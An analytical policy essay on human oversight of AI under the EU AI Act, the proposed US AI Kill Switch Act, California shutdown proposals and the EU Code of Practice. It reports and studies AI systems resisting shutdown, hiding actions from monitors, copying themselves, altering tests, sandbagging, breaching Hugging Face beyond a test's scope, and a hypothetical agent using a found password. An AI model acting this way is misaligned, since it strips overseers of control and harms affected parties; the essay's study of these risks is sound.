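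Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures. This flexibility suits a rule that covers both hospitals and banks, but it also makes a weak arrangement easy to defend. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart may show that someone has authority, but not whether she has the time or knowledge to use it.

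Another problem is that the clause on automation bias is addressed to providers, while Laux and Ruschemeier note that deployers control many of the bias's likely causes, including workload, tiredness and poor training. They argue that Article 26(2) should be read as requiring deployers to deal with these causes too. This reading is plausible, but the article doesn't mention automation bias.

### A competent overseer and a machine that does not resist

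The two articles rest on the assumptions that the overseer can recognise when the system is wrong and that the system will not work against her.

In the earlier off-switch example, the machine stopped deferring once its overseer erred more than about 18% of the time. Article 14 sets no such threshold, and although Article 26 requires a competent overseer, neither article requires anyone to measure how often the overseer errs. The provider must still make it possible to stop the system, regardless of what the machine would gain by deferring. This requirement is suited to badly built machines, which were Carey's concern, but it doesn't ensure that the overseer's interventions will improve the results.

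Most of the systems in Annex III fit the assumption about machines. A credit-scoring model produces a score and cannot interfere with the person who reads it. An AI agent that can run programs and send messages might be able to. If it disabled its own stop button, the provider would struggle to argue that it had met paragraph 4(e). But an agent could also leave the button working and give its overseer reassuring but incomplete reports. Paragraph 4(a) requires that people be able to detect "anomalies", which might cover such reports, but the article doesn't address a system that hides anomalies.

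Sterz and colleagues define oversight as effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it means | Where the Act covers it | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can do something that changes the outcome | 14(4)(d) and (e), 26(2) | The stop button does not work |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the system, the risk and her options | 14(4)(a), (b) and (c), 26(2) | She cannot tell when an output is wrong |
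| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | Partly 14(4)(b), (d) and (e) | The work is so dull that her attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Almost nowhere | Overriding the system would conflict with her other duties |

The gap in the last row matters because overseers often have another job to do. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite the strongest candidates. If the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to add people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict. Requiring her to explain each override in a report can also backfire, because she may let a doubtful decision stand rather than file one.

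People are also less likely to notice the rare mistakes of a system that is almost always right, because it is rational for them to give their attention to something else.

### What happened when recruiters and lenders used AI

The Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested oversight on people who do this kind of work. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

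The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left them out. The fair version was less accurate, at 84.5% compared with about 91–92%. These figures may be too high because the researchers did not set aside data for a final test.

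Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from the fair software and 477 saw them from the generic software. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

People followed the software much less than the term "automation bias" suggests. Even when it gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little more often than by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following either version, and as a group they earned no more than those who decided alone.

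Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's advice even when it is good. But the advice changed whom they chose. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women. With the fair software this preference disappeared, and with the generic software, which strongly favoured men, it turned into discrimination against women. The generic software also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair version did not reduce nationality bias.

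The researchers had told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but this didn't prevent the discrimination. The warning resembles the notice a provider might add to comply with paragraph 4(b), although it wasn't about automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

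The experiment doesn't show how much of the software's bias the professionals removed, because it included no group of decisions made by the software alone. The stakes were also low, at a few euros. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The Act doesn't address this problem of intentions. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

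Other research suggests that the design of the task can help. Sterz and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which 199 people made decisions with an AI's advice. Designs that made people think about a case for themselves reduced over-reliance more than designs that only explained the advice, although people liked them less. Sterz and colleagues also cite a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) of staff at an American child-welfare hotline. The staff were less likely to follow their software's recommendations in cases where a fault had made it show the wrong risk score. They were doing real work with serious consequences, so the study is good evidence that experienced people can sometimes catch a machine's errors.

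These results do not support giving every overseer the same warning. Some people trust the machine too much and others too little, and a notice that corrects one fault may worsen the other. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that paragraph 4(b) could encourage providers to design systems that make people reject good advice. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this risk, since people who override the system too often at least still make the decision themselves.

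### A reviewer who barely reduces the errors

The effect of oversight depends on how many right decisions reviewers overturn as well as how many wrong ones they catch. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about benefit claims and gets 80 wrong, and reviewers catch 40% of the wrong decisions but overturn 3% of the right ones. These numbers are invented, but neither rate would look alarming in a busy office.

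| | The system was right (920) | The system was wrong (80) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 0 errors | 80 errors | 80 |
| Reviewers overturn | about 28 | 32 | – |
| After review | about 28 new errors | 48 remaining errors | about 76 |

The reviewers examine 1,000 files and reduce the number of errors by about four. If they overturned more than about 3.5% of the right decisions, they would add more errors than they removed.

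A more accurate system would make the same reviewers harmful. If it got only 40 decisions wrong, they would correct 16 of them and spoil about 29 good ones, so the errors would rise from 40 to about 53. In general, if the system errs with probability p, and reviewers catch a share c of its errors and wrongly overturn a share f of its correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors only when

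pc > (1 − p)f.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally serious. Wrongly refusing a benefit to a family that can't pay its rent is usually worse than wrongly paying a small amount. If the 32 corrected decisions were mostly wrongful refusals and the 28 new errors were mostly small overpayments, the review could be well worth having.

### Why a breach is hard to prove

An authority that suspected such a failure would find paragraph 4(b) difficult to use, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier explain why evidence of it is hard to get. One bad decision proves little, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Psychologists normally show a bias by running experiments with many decisions, but repeating an office's past work under experimental conditions would be slow and expensive. No standard test for automation bias exists yet.

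To show that a reviewer relied on the system too much, an authority also needs to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. But a reviewer may still consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not use the provider's threshold.

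They conclude that expert testimony is the only practical evidence for now. A psychologist could examine what the overseers had learned about automation bias and use the times of their decisions to look for lapses in attention. For instance, a reviewer who approved 200 complicated files in an hour spent an average of 18 seconds on each.

Data protection law offers an approach that does not depend on anyone's state of mind. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the agency's automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, have a reviewer with full power to say no, and still be making automated decisions under the court's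 test.

### The case for Article 14

Laux and Ruschemeier also provide the best defence of the article. They reject the reading that a provider only has to enable awareness and can do so with a warning in the manual. Paragraph 1 requires people to be able to oversee the system *effectively*, they argue, and a provider that never checks whether its measures work cannot know that it has met that standard. On this view, the experiments show which arrangements would fail to comply with the article, rather than discrediting it.

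Oversight can also do more than correct individual decisions. A person who notices that a system has started rejecting every applicant from one town can stop it before it rejects more, a benefit that doesn't appear in an average error rate. People may also handle unusual cases better. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, found in a case study of lending that human judgement was indispensable in ambiguous cases. A case study can't show how often this judgement was right, but it identifies where a reviewer is most likely to be useful.

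This defence succeeds as a reading of the law, but "effectively" has no numerical threshold, so each authority and court will have to decide how much oversight is enough. Companies will not know the answer in advance, and many will probably do what is easiest to document.

### Records and wording that would expose a failure

In the benefits example, a log of overrides would be misleading. It would record about 60 overrides in 1,000 cases, which looks like active oversight, but not that only 32 of them were right or that reviewers missed 48 errors.

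To find this out, an inspector would need the system's proposal, the person's final decision and the time the person spent on each case. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, but these may not include the person's decision. *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA), recommends recording both the proposal and the decision, but it has no legal force.

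The inspector would also need the correct answers. Independent reviewers could provide them by deciding a random sample of cases again without seeing the first result. This is better than waiting for results, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and those it accepted may default long after the six-month minimum for keeping logs. The sample must include decisions that reviewers left alone, since looking only at overrides and complaints would miss most of the errors that nobody noticed. In the example, a sample of 200 of the 940 decisions left alone would contain about 10 errors.

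AESIA's guide also describes a way to test overseers before a system goes live. The provider builds in a "forced error" mode that produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer checks whether the overseers catch them. In AESIA's example, the software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to reject it and give the right one. AESIA limits this mode to test environments because a planted error could lead to a real mistake in live use. People who know they are taking a test may pay more attention than usual, so the test will probably overstate how well they catch errors in normal use.

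A drafter who wanted to require working oversight, and not just the means for it, could build on these methods:

1. Before using a high-risk system, the deployer must test its overseers on a realistic mix of correct and incorrect outputs, under their normal workload.
2. The deployer must record what share of the incorrect outputs they corrected and what share of the correct outputs they overturned.
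3. The deployer may rely on oversight as a safeguard only if these results show that the system and its overseers together cause less harm than the system alone.
4. During use, the deployer must log each proposal and each final decision, and have independent reviewers check a random sample of the cases, including those where the overseer agreed with the system.
5. If the oversight stops reducing harm, the deployer must improve it or suspend the system.

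If reviewers fail the test, the last item stops the company from using that failure as a reason to remove them and let the system decide alone. The rule should require the company to either improve oversight or suspend the system. The drafter must also say how to weigh different kinds of error, or each company will choose the weighting that makes its results look best.

Such a rule would cost more than Article 14 does, especially for small organisations with few cases to sample. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would demand experiments for every high-risk system. They propose that the European standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified. The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in draft when AESIA issued its guide in December 2025. A checklist would be cheaper and would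 at least deal with known causes such as workload and screen design, but a company could complete it without finding out how many errors its reviewers miss. A drafter might therefore reserve the full test for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as refusing asylum or stopping someone's benefits.

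## Requiring that the system can be shut down

The "stop" button in Article 14 of the EU AI Act stops a single high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool. Lawmakers in the United States have proposed broader shutdown rules for the most capable models. Newspapers call these rules a "kill switch", a term that doesn't distinguish between the company's technical ability to stop its servers, the model's tendency to allow this, and the state's authority to order it.

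The legal authority to order a shutdown, the technical ability to carry it out, and a model's disposition to allow it can each exist without the others. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. According to Anthropic, the department had learned of a way to bypass one model's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The government relied on a law written for another purpose, and Anthropic had the technical ability to suspend access. The models' disposition did not matter because Anthropic did not need their cooperation to cut off its users.

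A model's disposition toward being shut down starts to matter when the model can act beyond the servers its developer controls, or can hide what it is doing from the people who decide whether to stop it.

### California's "full shutdown" duty

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required a developer, before it started training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to the bill digest on LegiPlex, a legislation tracker. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them. The bill required only the technical ability to shut down, and it gave no agency an emergency power to order a shutdown.

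Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes his view that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected to applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of how it is used. Neither point is an argument against being able to shut a model down, but the veto blocked the shutdown requirement along with the rest of the bill.

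The state's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, became law in 2025. A California State Assembly analysis of an amended draft described its shutdown provision as "a disclosure requirement only". Developers would have to disclose information about their ability to shut down a model under their control, but the bill did not require them to have that ability.

### Which companies the federal bill covers

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill, would impose a technical duty and create a power to order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would enforce it through its cybersecurity agency.

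A "covered technology" is an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A "covered entity" is a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the technology to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

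The revenue condition may leave a gap. If "the technology" means one particular model, a model released in March 2027 will have earned nothing in 2026, and its developer might have no duties for it until January 2028. By then a newer model may have replaced it. If the phrase means all of the developer's large models together, there is no gap. DHS could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year. When it updates them, it must consider, among other things, how developers make their models' weights available. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers.

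### What the company must be able to do

DHS would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce answers or actions
- end users' access
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or DHS identifies as a risk
- shut the system down.

SB 1047 explicitly required developers to be able to stop training, but this list does not mention training. "Shut down" might include halting a training run, though a company could argue otherwise. The list also leaves out anything an AI agent has already started elsewhere, such as a program running on someone else's computer.

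Under the bill's text, DHS must consider requiring developers to be able to slow a model down, reduce its computing power, disable one of its capabilities or move dependent services to a backup, but it could decide to require none of these. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), overstates this provision when it says that developers would have to be able to "throttle" their systems as well as shut them down.

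A calculation with invented figures shows why the milder measures are worth having. If an incident has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, the expected loss is $100 million.

| Measure | Expected damage avoided | Cost to users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the model down | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Disable one dangerous capability, removing 80% of the risk | $80 million | $5 million | $75 million |

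A company that has built only an off-switch cannot take the better option.

### How research ideas become legal triggers

The bill defines four kinds of "covered incident". The company must report any such incident to DHS within 15 days of learning of it, and each kind gives the Secretary of Homeland Security grounds for an emergency order.

| Covered incident | Related research idea | What DHS would have to establish |
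|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | The off-switch problem | Someone gave the instruction, and someone or something interfered with it |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage | None in particular | The system's conduct caused the harm, and the developer or operator did not intend the conduct |
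| The system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Deception by AI systems | The system hid something, and did not merely fail to report it |
| A "loss-of-control scenario" | Misalignment | The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend |

Some of these ideas were already circulating in Congress. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938 (reproduced on Congress.wiki), defined "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior", the latter being an AI system's behaviour to deceive its designers or operators.

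The sabotage clause covers more than the research does. Unlike the concealment clause, which applies only when the system itself hides something, the sabotage clause could also cover an employee who blocks a shutdown. This is useful because a company's staff may have their own reasons to keep a profitable model running.

The loss-of-control clause covers a system that pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The bill lists four examples:

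1. The system disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting.
2. It changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation.
3. It subverts a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. It gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which disables its off-switch only to do what its owner asked, shows a weakness in this wording. Its maker could argue that the robot has no unintended goal, and that the examples only illustrate ways of pursuing one. DHS could reply that avoiding shutdown is a goal nobody intended. The sabotage clause would avoid this dispute if someone had already ordered the robot to shut down, but the robot might disable the switch before anyone tried to use it.

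The bill does not require developers to find out in advance whether a model would resist being shut down. In a statement supporting the bill, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that advanced models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. He named no study, so his statement is weak evidence of how often this happens. If he is right, the bill handles such results badly, because it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately trying to provoke failures). A developer that saw its model resist shutdown in the laboratory would not have to report it.

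### Would an ordinary malfunction count?

A crash or a wrong answer probably would not be a loss-of-control scenario, because a program that crashes or makes an arithmetic mistake is not pursuing a goal. Many everyday faults are harder to classify. A coding assistant trained to fix faulty programs might learn to alter the tests so that the faulty programs pass, or a customer-service model might learn to please people by promising refunds that the company does not offer. Read literally, the clause covers both, since each system pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

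The clause also sets no minimum level of harm. The company could therefore have to report to DHS because of the refund promises, and the Secretary could have grounds for an order, although the order would have to be proportionate.

However, excluding all malfunctions would be a mistake. The sign error that made Carey's machine ignore its owner's commands is a malfunction, and it is the case in which people most need to be able to stop the machine. It differs from the refund promises in how much harm it can do and in whether people can still correct it.

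Proof is another difficulty. Officials cannot observe a model's goal, so they would have to infer it from behaviour, and the developer could usually describe the same behaviour as an error. A drafter could avoid much of this by defining the incident through conduct. For example, the clause could apply when a system:

1. disables, evades or misleads a control
2. continues after an authorised person has told it to stop, or
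3. takes an unauthorised action that creates a credible risk of serious harm.

This wording would cover the coffee robot and Carey's machine without covering the refund promises.

### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models were responsible. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reported that they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and they went beyond the intended scope of the test to reach solutions stored in Hugging Face's systems.

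The sponsors announced that their bill "addresses the problems" caused by this breach, but the printed draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) noted that the lawmakers cited the breach as an example afterwards. The drafters therefore probably did not have it in mind, and their text may not cover it.

The main obstacle is the bill's exclusion of structured testing. OpenAI stated that the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such an event. The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since companies might test less if every failure they provoked became a federal incident. DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing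 in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined and that its evaluation was still running. DHS's reading is more sensible because Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test, but the outcome in court would be uncertain.

Broadband Breakfast also notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and that one of the models was unreleased. This obstacle is weaker, because the bill applies the third-party condition to the company and defines the technology only by its computing cost. A company that qualifies through its public products may therefore have duties for its unreleased models too, if they cost enough to develop.

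DHS would still have to match the breach to one of the four kinds of incident. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". On this view, OpenAI intended the goal, if not the methods, and there was no loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI, however, called the breach a "warning shot" in a statement quoted in Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), and wrote that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It also referred to agents working around technical controls and using unapproved channels, which might fit the concealment clause if they hid from a monitor.

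A drafter could remove the doubt about testing by stating in one sentence that the exclusion ends when the system acts on a computer, account or person outside the test without the owner's or person's consent.

Even a bill that clearly covered the breach might not have stopped it, because nobody can order the shutdown of an agent they have not identified. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July, but the company found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. This delay supports part of an objection from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, quoted in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). Gates wants lawmakers to require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism, because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being turned off. But monitoring helps only if someone can act on what it finds,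 so the breach is better evidence for requiring both.

### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident "has occurred". The order can require any of the listed shutdown measures. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company carries out the order and DHS gets no direct access to its servers. The company must also preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. DHS must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the company's premises, and the Secretary must report to Congress.

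The bill does not allow an order based only on a credible risk of an incident, although one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described it as if it did. The difference is smaller than it looks, because if a model hides an action from its monitor, a covered incident has already occurred, even if the action has not yet harmed anyone.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary gives no answer, the request fails. The order stays in force meanwhile, so a company that objects in the last hour could spend a week under it awaiting a decision from the department that issued it. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and does not require DHS to lift one when the danger has passed.

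The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company that only just meets the revenue condition earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so each day of disobeying an order could cost it about two weeks' revenue. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. DHS could then refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to order compliance.

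Another clause weakens the duty considerably by not counting a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The clause has no exception for emergencies, so a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during one could have a month to repair it without paying a fine. The bill does not require companies to test the mechanism beforehand, and the shutdown standards that DHS must publish are voluntary.

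### Copies that the developer cannot stop

A shutdown requirement works only on copies of a model controlled by someone subject to the requirement. A developer cannot switch off copies that other people run from published or stolen weights.

SB 1047's shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act does not state this limit. If it required a company to be able to stop every copy, it would in effect ban publishing the weights of a covered model, because the company could not stop copies run by others. The more natural reading is that the company must be able to stop only the copies it runs itself, because the text refers to technology "of such covered entity". Under that reading, a company can comply fully while thousands of other copies keep running.

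A developer that publishes weights without hosting the model might escape the duty, because the definition of a covered entity requires an interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism". But the definition applies to whoever operates the system, even if another company trained it, so a cloud provider that earns $500 million from a downloaded model would have to be able to stop its own copy. Smaller hosts and private users would not be covered.

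A November 2026 California government report on AI safety concedes that it is difficult to disable models already running on independent servers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. An emergency order comes too late for those copies, so a legislature that wants to control the risk from them has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

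### False assurance, misuse and dependence

Thierer also warns in Reason that the bill could create "a false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's requirement and doing no more. The sponsors' announcement came four days before his criticism, so it does not reply to it directly. Its main argument is that no law currently requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervention. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, adds that companies able to stop their agents will win customers and release products faster. That may be true, but it does not show that the required mechanism would work in an emergency. Thierer's warning is most persuasive on testing, the weakest part of the bill, and regular tests would address much of his concern.

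His other concern is that officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop an attack with it. The bill's text gives some grounds for this. After an incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend users the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. An official could use a minor incident as a pretext for cutting off critics, especially since the bill defines loss of control so broadly. The requirements of proportionality, a report to Congress and judicial review provide some protection. Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process", and his announcement describes the use of export law against Anthropic's models as awkward. But the bill would leave the export law in place, so officials could still use it.

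TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the more practical problem of what happens to businesses that depend on a model when the government shuts it down. The bill partly addresses this by requiring DHS, when it writes the rules on shutdown capability, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving services to a backup. But an emergency order has to be proportionate only to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The Secretary could consider a hospital's reliance on the model, but the order clause does not require it. Adding the harm from the shutdown itself to the proportionality test would close this gap.

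### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act is not law. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress does not, the bill lapses and a member will have to introduce it again. Giella reports that in September the Senate blocked Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would also have required developers to install a way to shut down their systems.

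Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January, when his party takes control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at a minimum of 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Before the election, President Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Members are also considering other bills on the most capable models, including the FRONTIER Act.

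California may move sooner. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a kill switch, two years after he vetoed such a requirement. He released their recommendations on 18 November. The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

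CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Al Bayan adds that independent testers would regularly check that models cannot resist shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. The state could order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed.

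These recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

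## Requiring developers to assess their models for misalignment

The AI Kill Switch Act would not require developers to check in advance whether their models resist being shut down. European law comes closer to requiring this. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to look for systemic risks and reduce them, and the voluntary Code of Practice describes how to do so for loss of control. The code uses terms from alignment research more openly than the EU Act does.

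### The four duties in Article 55

The article applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The evaluation must use state-of-the-art methods and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures. The risk assessment must cover the sources of systemic risk from developing, selling or using the model.

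These four duties are mostly procedural. The article requires a provider to mitigate systemic risk but does not specify how low that risk must be. It has applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Providers can rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the four duties into ten commitments.

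### The propensities and definitions in the code

A propensity is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Appendix 1.3.2 of the chapter lists ten that may be sources of systemic risk:

1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
3. a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive
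4. a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure where information came from
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. lawlessness, meaning that the model acts without reasonable regard to the duties the law would impose on a person in its position, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected
8. harmful resistance to goal modification, along with "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" behaviour
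9. collusion between the model and other AI models or systems
10. poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems.

The first two entries go further than Recital 110, which mentions only intent. But the chapter does not define intent or values, so a provider has to decide whose intent and which values to test against.

The eighth entry comes closer to the off-switch problem than anything else in these texts. The word "harmful" allows for a model that rightly refuses to let a thief change its goals, but it also lets a provider argue that the resistance it found in its model was harmless.

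The glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". This includes detecting a test and deliberately performing badly to evade oversight. The definition is easier to apply because an inspector would not have to prove that the model meant to mislead anyone. But it may be too broad, since a model that keeps inventing the same false fact could count as deceptive.

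Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes. This European definition depends on whether people can still control the model, whereas the American bill's definition depends on the system's unintended goal, which nobody can observe. The European definition would cover Russell's coffee robot once its owner could no longer reliably switch it off, whatever goal the robot had.

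### A coding agent that exceeds its permissions

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that writes and runs software for business customers, and that in six of 2,000 trial tasks, the model lacked permission to change a database, found an engineer's password in a file and used it without being told to. This hypothetical case shows how the code's requirements apply to one risk.

The provider must have a general rulebook, called a Safety and Security Framework, that describes how it assesses and accepts risk. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model. Within five business days of completing it, the provider must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

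#### Identifying the risk (Commitment 2)

Loss of control is one of four risks that the chapter requires every signatory to assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Each signatory looks for any further systemic risks itself, through a process it has to describe.

The provider must then develop scenarios, such as one in which the agent takes a password, makes the change, and deletes the log entry that would have revealed it. The provider decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them. This choice affects every later step, because if no scenario has the agent hiding what it did, the provider may never test for that.

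#### Analysing it (Commitment 3)

The provider now tests the agent, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its methods must be at least state of the art, include open-ended testing, and reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers. The provider must record the results, explain how it scored them, and state its estimate in any form it chooses. A label such as "moderate" is enough.

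The tests must measure "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", where affordances include a model's tools and access. Read literally, "and/or" would let a provider test whether an agent *can* steal a password without measuring how often it does so unprompted. Under the chapter, signatories should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which counts against this reading. A drafter could remove the ambiguity by requiring tests of both capabilities and propensities for loss of control.

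Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model or the provider searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. A provider that could not find evaluators must allow for the extra uncertainty.

#### Deciding whether it is acceptable (Commitment 4)

For loss of control, the provider must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses these tiers to decide what risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

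The provider sets the tiers itself, and under the chapter they must refer to the model's capabilities but need not refer to its propensities. The provider could therefore define its next tier by a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server and keep running there. The coding agent cannot do this, so it would stay below that tier however often it takes passwords. The provider must still consider all its findings, including the six cases, when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the measurable part of the test can miss misalignment altogether.

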